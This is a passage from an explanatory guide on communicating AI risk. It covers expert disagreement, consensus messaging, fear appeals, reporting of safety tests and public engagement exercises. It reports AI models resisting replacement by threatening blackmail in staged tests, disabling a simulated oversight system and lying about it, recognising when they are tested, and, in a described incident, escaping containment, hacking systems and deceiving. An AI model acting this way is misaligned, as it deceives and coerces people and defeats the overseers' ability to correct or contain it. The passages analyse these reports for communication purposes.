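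Bender, Gebru and their co-authors were replying to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They objected that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing. Bender made the case again in May 2025 in *The AI Con*, a book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Mitchell's recent work has more in common with Bengio's. In February 2025 she and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, because the risk to people grows as they give agents more control.

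Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute about loss of control to three questions: whether AI will acquire the necessary abilities, whether it will tend to use them against people's wishes, and where people will deploy it. People can draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment. In a laboratory test they describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. People who share Hinton's view will see an early form of what he fears, while those who share Narayanan's can reply that the instruction was extreme and the setting artificial, and that agents still failed at long tasks.

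### How consensus messages work

Climate scientists had the opposite problem, because they agreed almost completely and much of the public didn't know it. A consensus message tells an audience how many experts agree on a claim, and the best-known example is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. van der Linden (2021) reviews research on the gateway belief model, which explains how such a message could lead to support for action:

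1. The message raises people's estimate of how many experts agree.
2. People who now see more agreement become more likely to believe the claim and to worry about it.
3. People who believe the claim and worry about it become more likely to support public action.

The effect shrinks at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message raises perceived agreement by 0.5 standard deviations, that belief rises by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived agreement, and that support rises by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of belief. The effect on support is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04 standard deviations, which most experiments are too small to detect.

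The evidence is also weaker for the later steps. Experimenters choose at random who sees the message, so they can tell that it changed people's estimates. After that, they usually only observe that people whose estimates rose more also changed their beliefs more, and something else about those people could explain both.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people. Before seeing any message, participants guessed on average that about 85% of climate scientists agreed. Telling them that the figure was 97% had an effect of d = 0.47 on their estimates, but only 0.06 to 0.10 on their beliefs about climate change and 0.05 on their worry. It did not directly increase support for public action. If someone who saw the message were paired at random with someone who did not, the person who saw it would give the higher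 estimate of agreement about 63 times in 100, but would hold the stronger belief only 52 or 53 times.

The team also tried a longer message, which added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but it worked no better. One likely reason is that participants already guessed about 84%, so there was little to correct. Consensus messages work by surprising people, and these worked best on those who had underestimated the agreement most, including people on the political right and those who distrusted climate scientists. The samples were not representative, since 68% of participants had a university degree.

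#### What people conclude about the scientists

People also draw conclusions about the experts from a consensus message. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked 847 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, participants rated how likely the claim was to be true and how skilled and how biased the scientists were.

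Each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief in a claim by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale, or about 12 points between an even split and 99%. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Both reactions are reasonable. Scientists may agree because they are good at finding the truth, or because they would say the same thing whatever the evidence. For 26% of people, more agreement lowered belief on average, and 54% believed the claim less at 99% than at 97%. The skill result is more reliable than the bias result, because agreement had little effect on perceived bias in a further sample of 1,446 people.

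Orchinik and colleagues gave another group a paragraph about the long history of climate science, which raised belief by about two more points. AI researchers may need such explanations more than climate scientists do. Americans doubt AI scientists' trustworthiness more than their competence, so they could see a nearly unanimous warning from company staff as either expert judgement or a coordinated campaign.

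#### The two AI experiments

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (February 2026) reports two preregistered experiments. Messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it, but only indirectly. People who saw the messages perceived more agreement, and those who perceived more agreement had more favourable beliefs and more hope. Hope mattered more among people who thought scientists work well together, and beliefs mattered more among people who doubted it.

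These results suggest that the gateway belief model can apply to AI, but the messages were about AI that does good. A message about danger would have to work by raising worry instead of hope, and it would reflect badly on the profession sending it.

### Whether the method can be honest without a consensus

No survey supports telling the public that nearly all AI researchers expect a catastrophe. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, answers about extinction varied far too much to justify that claim. A speaker could still cite a high percentage of researchers who agree by weakening the claim until almost anyone would accept it, for example by saying that the risk is "not zero". That would be true, but listeners would take it to mean something much stronger.

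Choosing who counts as an expert can also produce a majority. Safety staff at AI companies worry more about loss of control than most researchers do, since many of them took the job because of that worry. People at an AI ethics conference would probably name other dangers first. An honest consensus message therefore has to include who was counted and exactly what they agreed on.

Narrower claims have wider support, and some are more useful to legislators. Bengio and colleagues report that testing models before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes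 ways of assessing the risk of losing control, and researchers can support that work whether they expect the risk to be large or small.

A speaker can accurately say that an international panel reached one of these conclusions. That doesn't show that nearly all researchers agree, because none of the conclusions comes with a count of the researchers who share it. The panels are also not fully independent of each other, since Bengio chaired the safety report and, with the journalist Maria Ressa, issued a message introducing the United Nations report.

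When a modest majority of a field agrees, speakers can report it accurately. In Orchinik's experiment, going from 50% to 75% agreement raised belief by about six points, so accurately saying that three-quarters agree still persuades some people.

### Three ways to speak together

#### A one-sentence statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." More than 350 people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

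Signatories accept that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing it should be a high priority for the world. They do not commit to a probability, date, cause or remedy, so they can include people who put the chance anywhere from 1% to 90%, people who want to ban advanced AI, and people who run companies building it.

The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. They explained that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that a brief statement might open up discussion. It suited that aim well, because the worry was hard to dismiss as fringe once the most cited researchers in the field had signed. The statement also contained no qualifications that journalists could leave out when quoting it.

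But the sentence is poor evidence of what its signatories believe. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then wrote on his blog two days later that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, was a danger worth taking seriously, and the headlines surprised him. If a careful signatory could misread a 22-word statement, a reader who sees only the headline is unlikely to know what the group agreed on.

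#### An assessment that records dissent

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated reviewers. Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers, and Kapoor was in the writing group. The report explains why some experts find it plausible that loss of control could lead to outcomes as extreme as extinction, and why others find it implausible. Legislators can learn from this much longer document what the experts disagree about, which the 2023 sentence could not convey.

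The AI report is modeled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the summaries later. The AI report's writers had full discretion over its content, which spared them that bargaining but left governments less committed to the result. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, so it would be wrong to quote it as the view of Hinton or Narayanan.

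Assessments can mislead by leaving out what their authors cannot agree on. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century, but its figures excluded faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, which scientists did not understand well enough to estimate. Many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. That year, Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues complained in *Science* that the panel's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention away from the most worrying possibilities.

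The AI report describes the most worrying possibility, but "some experts" and "others" don't show how many people hold each view. The 2026 edition also drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, on the grounds that other bodies cover them. The United Nations panel does cover human rights and the environment. Gebru could still fairly object that limiting a report to "emerging risks" is already a judgment about which harms deserve attention.

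Assessments also go out of date quickly. The report, which used evidence published before December 2025, said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months after it came out, METR published a figure of just over three hours.

#### A structured argument between opponents

In June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience thought it did before the debate, and slightly fewer thought so afterwards. A debate lets people hear each case from someone who believes it. But putting two speakers on each side suggests the field is evenly split, even if it isn't, and speakers trying to win have little reason to concede anything.

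Opponents make more progress when they work together over a longer period. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would close the gap by only about one percentage point. Much of their dispute was apparently about timing, since the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years and the worried group gave 40%.

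The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried to separate views on the speed of AI progress from views on its danger. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters answered many of the questions under specific scenarios for AI progress. Two people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can then find that they agree about how dangerous fast progress would be.

Researchers who disagree can still write something together that a legislator can use. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and may wipe out humanity. The five still disagreed about the future, but they agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that people should not put AI in charge of critical systems, and that companies should be more open about their models. Five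 people can't speak for a whole field, but their list is worth more than most statements by allies, because each side had to accept points that help the other. The main drawback is the effort, since few opponents will spend weeks on an article that gets less attention than an angry post.

### Rewriting a false consensus

Suppose a researcher plans to tell a legislator that "experts agree AI could kill everyone". The experts don't agree, "could" might mean anything from one in a million to even odds, and the legislator has nothing to do next. This version takes about 45 seconds:

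> AI researchers disagree about whether AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio take the danger seriously, while Yann LeCun thinks it is far-fetched. An international assessment in February 2026 found that AI systems could not yet escape control in this way. But it found that models more often recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. I think you should require companies to let independent testers examine their most capable models, whichever of these researchers is right.

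The legislator can check every factual claim and call the people named. The recommendation depends on a weakness in testing, not on who is right about extinction, and "in my view" marks it as a preference. The line about February 2026 needs a date because the finding may not hold for long. The same assessment found that AI systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

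Hinton might find this too calm, and LeCun might think it gives the danger too much weight. Naming people on both sides, like staging a debate, also doesn't show how many researchers agree with each. If the legislator asks, the speaker can add that the typical answer in a 2023 survey was about 5%, and that many researchers gave much higher or lower figures.

The estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cover financial catastrophes as well as deadly ones, so the speaker should not answer with them. They suit a different question, such as whether to spend more on defending banks and power grids. The experts were fairly pessimistic. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that they put all 24 risks above 5%, even with practical precautions.

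## Choosing which dangers to describe and how to describe them

Researchers who warn about AI also have to decide which danger to talk about. Critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Some people who fear extinction also advise against talking about it, because they think most listeners will ignore such warnings. Experiments have tested parts of both claims.

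### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

The distraction argument is that a newspaper has one front page, a committee has a few afternoons for hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget, so whatever they give to a speculative danger can't help someone whom a faulty algorithm has already refused a loan. Alex Hanna and Bender, who made this case in Scientific American in 2023, also think the distraction suits AI companies. They complained that too much AI research comes from company laboratories or industry-funded academics, and cited a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find "intelligence" in GPT-4.

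An editorial in *Nature* that June told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that examines the editorial, argues that the larger a possible disaster, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. This answers the complaint that extinction is too speculative to discuss, but it doesn't settle whether discussing it has drawbacks elsewhere.

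*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

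The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third). They did not reliably lower concern about present harms. Even people who had just read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely.

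One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few differences would probably appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold of P < 0.05 (P = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, small enough to be chance.

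Ratings are a weak test of the distraction argument, though, because a person can rate every danger nine out of ten, while a committee has to leave something off its agenda. A survey that asks about biased algorithms also reminds people of them, and distraction would ordinarily happen when nobody is asking. Hoes stated the conclusion cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

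The experiments also tested the public, but much of the argument is about the people who set agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

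Government actions in 2023 give some support to each side. At Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and only one with the effects on society. But President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and images of child abuse. Nobody knows what these governments and legislators would have done if researchers had never mentioned extinction.

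Speakers can probably describe the risk of extinction to a general audience without making people complacent about bias. In a ten-minute meeting with a minister, though, they should assume that time spent on one danger leaves less time for others.

### Whether extinction messages move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction do not mobilise the public, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public about AI. They and their co-authors take the risk of extinction seriously, but want to win support through worries people already have, such as those about jobs and children. They want to turn that support into measures such as testing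 before release and independent audits, which could also make a catastrophe less likely.

An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested which worries about AI people would find most compelling. It used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

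This method produces a clear ranking because people can't praise everything, but it only shows how the themes compare with each other. One theme had to come first and another last, whether all six would have led people to protest or none would have. Nobody in the survey signed a petition or called a politician. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one odd line, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real.

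The foundation's focus groups also cast doubt on the winning theme. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. So more people may agree with a message about jobs than act on it.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message of existential risk, though they concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that the psychological barriers they describe apply to AI. The Zurich experiments count against such a strong claim, since five headlines were enough to change people's ratings. A survey at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026 also counts against it. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered a moderator's questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes and the audience's questions for 13. About 180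 people came, and 89 of them completed matched surveys before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How familiar they already were with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
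| Moderately | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, presumably because the others had heard the arguments before. The experts' result comes from two people who lowered their estimates, so it could easily be due to chance. The study had no comparison group, everyone had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced.

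The Seismic and Harvard results are compatible. A slogan about extinction can be less effective than one about jobs, while an hour of argument changes some minds among people willing to sit through it. Speakers therefore need different material depending on whether they have one sentence or an hour.

Choosing a danger because it tests well also raises a problem of honesty. A researcher who worries about both jobs and extinction can reasonably start with jobs. One who cares mainly about extinction and hides it invites the same reaction as undisclosed shareholdings, and any journalist can read about the strategy in a published paper. The strategy may also fail to reduce the danger the speaker cares about most. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign about children could end with age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing about loss of control. Speakers are safer naming their main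 worry and then explaining which measure would also help with the listener's.

### Company heads or a real incident

People who talk about catastrophe need to make it plausible. They can cite worried experts or describe something that has already happened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, compares the two approaches. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they are reacting. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

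In July 2026 the script's argument was that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced this argument with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the revised story worked with both conservatives and liberals.

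This was small, qualitative research done to develop messages. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores and doesn't name a sponsor. The August script changed in other ways too. For example, it included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had not been very convincing, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes might have helped.

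The result is still plausible. Listeners can doubt a company head's motives, as the computer scientist Cal Newport does in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), but investigators can establish whether a break-in happened. Describing an incident can make such events seem more common than they are, because people judge how common something is by how easily they remember an example. A speaker who describes one escape should therefore say how many others are known, even if there are none.

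The July groups also supported all six policies Engagious described, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government testing and mandatory incident reporting. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures like these than to "more regulation".

### Frightening people who can do nothing

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. Most psychologists who study fear appeals divide the listener's reaction into two judgements. Listeners first judge the threat, meaning how bad the danger is and whether it could happen to them. If they see little threat, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they are able to take it. If they think both are true, they act to reduce the danger. If not, they may reduce their fear instead by avoiding the subject, deciding that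 the danger is exaggerated, or attacking the person who raised it.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, a fear appeal moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards its advice by d = 0.29. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would follow its advice more closely than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58 times in 100. The effect was 0.43 when the message told people that they could act or that acting would work, and 0.21 when it did not. It was also twice as large for advice about one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, as for advice about repeated ones.

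The meta-analysis "Appealing to Fear" found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired, so a warning without advice is weaker than one with advice but not useless. Highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05, a difference that could be due to chance), although only 21 samples allowed the comparison.

Messages that mentioned death still worked when researchers measured their effect on the same day (0.16), which is relevant to the claim that talk of death puts people off. The effect was smaller than for messages that did not mention death (0.34), but the margins of error overlapped slightly.

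Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, are more pessimistic. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour, and they found six. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). Attitudes are easier to change than behaviour, which may explain much of the disagreement. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but the one study that counted vaccinations found no difference.

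Most of this research is about health, and AI differs from health in a way that matters here. A smoker can quit, but someone who hears that AI may kill everyone within a decade can't do anything comparable. By the logic of the model, that person is likely to conclude that the speaker is a crank, or to stop listening. (Nobody has tested this for AI.) A better warning would include one thing to do and an honest account of what it could achieve:

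> A committee votes next month on whether outside experts must test the most powerful AI models before release. Your representative is on it. A call takes five minutes. One call won't decide the vote, but representatives notice when many people call about the same bill.

Fear can also persuade people of something false. In a 1974 experiment by Smart and Fejer, one of those Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, frightening messages about marijuana had almost no effect on people's intentions, but messages about a drug that did not exist had a very large effect (d = 1.66). People had no experience of the invented drug against which to judge the warning. Many people also lack such experience with advanced AI, so a speaker's success in persuading newcomers is little evidence that the argument is sound.

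### How a staged test became a scheming machine

Researchers often learn about dangerous behaviour by provoking it. In May 2025 Anthropic published a safety report on its new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. It read emails indicating that an engineer was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. In many runs it threatened to reveal the affair.

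News coverage soon left out details of the test. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), did not mention a test. Nolan's (2025) *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* also left the test out of its headline, but called it "fictional" in the summary underneath. By 29 June, a Fortune (2025) article opened by saying that Claude "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer" under threat of being unplugged, and a reader who stopped there would have believed that the engineer and the affair were real.

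By then Anthropic had published a larger study, with similar tests on models from several companies. Anthropic labelled its chart "Simulated Blackmail Rates" and explained that its researchers had searched for situations that would produce harmful behaviour. Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80.

The figure of 96% is easy to misread because it describes only what happens once the model is in that situation:

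chance of blackmail in real use = chance that such a situation arises × chance of blackmail when it does

If one office in 100,000 put a model in this position (an invented number), there would be about one case of blackmail per 100,000 offices. The test doesn't measure how often the situation arises, which could change as companies give AI systems more access to their email.

Some of the exaggeration came from researchers as well as journalists. In November 2025 the television programme *60 Minutes* interviewed the Anthropic researcher Joshua Batson, whose team studies activity inside the company's model, Claude. CBS News reports that when Claude recognised it was about to be shut down, the team saw patterns that they "identified as panic". The programme told viewers that Claude has no thoughts or feelings, but most people who hear the word "panic" will still imagine some. If the team had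 measured activity that also appears when Claude processes text about panic, they could have described it that way.

In *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects that coverage led people to think the blackmail had occurred naturally, when skilled researchers had worked hard to corner the model. He is right that the staging mattered and that reports often left it out. But the result appeared in most runs, and in models from several companies, so it was not a fluke. Ng also blames talk of danger for Americans' distrust of AI, but the surveys he cites measure the distrust without showing its cause.

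Keeping such results private would be worse. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, adds in the rest of the headline that people also deserve to understand what the behaviour means. Researchers can help by writing a first sentence that is hard to shorten misleadingly:

> We designed a scenario in an invented company to provoke harmful behaviour, and Claude Opus 4 wrote a blackmail threat in 96 of 100 runs. We have not seen it do this in real use.

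An editor could still cut "invented", but only deliberately. The second sentence was true in June 2025, and anyone repeating it would need to check that it still is. That sentence also shouldn't suggest that staged tests can be ignored, because the Hugging Face incident a year later involved a real escape.

### Describing a test result to a reporter

- Say in the first sentence whether the people, company and events were real or invented.
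- Name the model and version, give the date of the test, and say whether the public can use that version.
- Explain what instructions the model had, what it was able to do, and whether it had a harmless way to reach its goal.
- Give the count, such as 96 of 100 runs, and also say how many other scenes you tried before you found this one.
- Give a comparison, such as an older model, or the same scene without the threat of shutdown.
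- Describe what the model produced. "It wrote a threat" is an observation, while "it panicked" is an interpretation.
- Say whether anyone has seen the behaviour in real use, and how hard they have looked.
- If a newer version passes, say whether its developers trained it on similar scenes. It may have learned to handle the test and nothing more. (Anthropic said that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when its researchers retested it.)
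- Say who outside your organisation has repeated the result, or that nobody has.
- Tell the reporter what you think should happen next, and make clear that this is your opinion.
- Offer a short, accurate headline, because the reporter may not write the one that appears. "AI model blackmails fictional engineer in safety test" is still a good story.

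## Involving the public in the decision

Researchers who brief reporters well still decide what the public needs to hear, but they give up some of that control in a public engagement exercise. Governments have run these exercises on new technologies since the 1980s, so there is a record of how often anyone acted on the results.

### Four formats and nine criteria

Formats differ mainly in how people get a place, what they hear, and whether they answer together or separately.

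| Format | How people get a place | How they learn | What they produce | Typical size and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | Organisers choose a small, varied panel | Preparatory weekends, then questions to experts they helped to choose | A joint report | 12 to 16 people, two weekends and a conference of a few days |
| Citizens' assembly | A lottery, adjusted so that the group resembles the population | Talks by experts and campaigners, then discussion in small groups | Recommendations, usually after a vote | 50 to 150 people, several weekends |
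| Deliberative poll | A random sample | A balanced briefing, small groups and questions to experts | Individual answers to the same questions before and after | A few hundred people, one weekend |
| Open consultation | Anyone can take part | A document, website or public meeting | Separate responses | No limit, often 6 to 12 weeks |

The consensus conference gives laypeople the most control over the agenda, but its panel of 14 people can't represent a country. A deliberative poll measures how opinions shift as people learn more. If the organisers also survey similar people who stayed at home, they can tell whether the event caused the shift. An open consultation attracts mostly people with strong opinions.

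In 2000 the researchers Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer drew nine criteria for judging these exercises from earlier writing on the subject. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises*, divide them into two groups. Five concern whether people will accept the exercise as fair:

- Representativeness: the participants are a broadly representative sample of the affected public.
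- Independence: the organisers run the process without bias.
- Early involvement: the public takes part as soon as value judgements matter.
- Influence: the results have a genuine effect on policy.
- Transparency: outsiders can see what is going on and how officials reach decisions.

The other four concern how well the organisers run it:

- Resources: participants have the information, time and other help they need.
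- Task definition: participants know what they are supposed to do.
- Structured decision making: the exercise helps people work through the decision and shows how they did so.
- Cost effectiveness: the exercise is worth the money.

None of the nine criteria measures whether the final decision was good, because people who disagree about a technology will disagree about that too. A panel could therefore meet all nine and still make a bad recommendation.

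### Consensus conferences in Denmark

The Danish parliament set up a Board of Technology in 1986, and the Board made the consensus conference famous. In a typical conference, according to *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007), 14 to 16 citizens read introductory material, draft their own questions, and pick experts from a planning committee's list of suggestions. They question the experts in public, then write a joint report. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a recent evaluation of the format, describes two preparatory weekends before the public event.

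Admirers of the model say that it directly shaped Danish law, but few cases support them. In two early ones, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme after a 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, and opposed irradiating any food except dry spices after a 1989 conference on food irradiation. Even in these cases, members of parliament may already have been wary of the technologies. *Nations at ease with radical knowledge* (Horst and Irwin, 2010) found it very hard to identify conference recommendations that had gone directly into policy. *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998), which drew on a survey of and interviews with Danish members of parliament, concluded that public participation should support other ways of assessing technology, not replace them.

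Horst and Irwin think the conferences mattered for another reason: they expressed a Danish ideal, which goes back to the nineteenth-century priest and politician N.F.S. Grundtvig, that ordinary people see the common good more clearly than specialists do. That claim may be true, though it is hard to test, and the ideal did not protect the Board. In 2002 a new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, complained of a "tyranny of experts", and his government put the Board on a list of bodies to close. The Board survived with less money. Participedia, an online catalogue of engagement exercises, counts more than 20 of its conferences between 1987 and 2011. In 2011 the government decided to dissolve the Board. A private foundation took over in June 2012, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*.

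### GM Nation?

In 2003 Britain tried something much larger, a national debate on whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The government promised to listen to the public before deciding, and set aside £250,000 for the debate. Hagan reported in *Public debate or PR stunt?* that the government's own advisers called the sum "derisory" and warned that the exercise could look like public relations. The government then doubled the budget and allowed more time. Michael Meacher, environment minister until 2003, told the Open University that the government had been mean with money because it didn't want too many people to join in.

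The debate, called GM Nation?, ran for six weeks from 3 June. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the debate's official evaluators, describes six large meetings with about 1,000 people in total, about 40 meetings hosted by councils and other big organisations, and an estimated 600 local ones. Some 20,000 people attended a meeting, and the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires.

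Anyone could take part, so the organisers expected campaigners to turn up in large numbers. As a check, they recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population into ten "narrow-but-deep" groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. In between, its members looked into GM crops on their own and kept diaries of what they found.

After the debate, the evaluators commissioned a survey of 1,363 people chosen to represent the country. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compares this survey with the open questionnaires, and Ipsos' *GM Food* gives the survey's main results. The description of the other two groups comes from the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*.

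| | Open debate | Recruited groups | National survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36,553 questionnaires | 77 | 1,363 |
| How they came to take part | They chose to | Organisers recruited them | Interviewers filled quotas |
| Views on GM | Just over half wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances | No fixed position, more doubt, and a preference for delay over a ban | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither |

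The open debate therefore exaggerated outright opposition, although it correctly showed that supporters were scarce. The survey of 1,363 people is the better guide to what Britain thought, despite being much smaller. A random sample of 36,553 would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, against nearly three points for 1,363, but margins of error only cover chance differences in who is sampled, not bias from who chooses to reply.

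Over the two weeks, the recruited groups became more convinced that GM could have medical benefits, but also more worried about its risks. The board in charge of the debate concluded that the more people engaged with GM, the harder their attitudes became, according to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003). This is the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. But the result comes from only 77 people, with no comparison group that did no reading, in a summer when GM crops were in the news. Two critics, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend, objected in *Nature* to the organisers' claim that the groups showed ordinary people had much the same values as the activists.

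#### What participants thought of the exercise

Rowe and his fellow evaluators received 620 short questionnaires from people at the six large meetings. Of these respondents, 78% felt able to have their say and 61% thought the organisers were not pushing a particular view. But 80% thought the debate had come too late to influence policy, and 72% did not believe the government would take their feedback seriously. Of the 420 people who returned a longer questionnaire, 83% said it was unclear how the results would be used. About two-thirds of respondents had a degree, compared with a fifth of the population.

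Answers about timing, influence and hidden motives tended to go together, and answers about how the meetings ran formed a separate cluster. So someone could enjoy a well-run meeting and still think it pointless, and better facilitators would not have changed that opinion.

Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, reporting on the same evaluation, blamed the debate's flaws partly on time, money and political pressure, and partly on organisers who lacked the expertise to design it.

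#### What the government did

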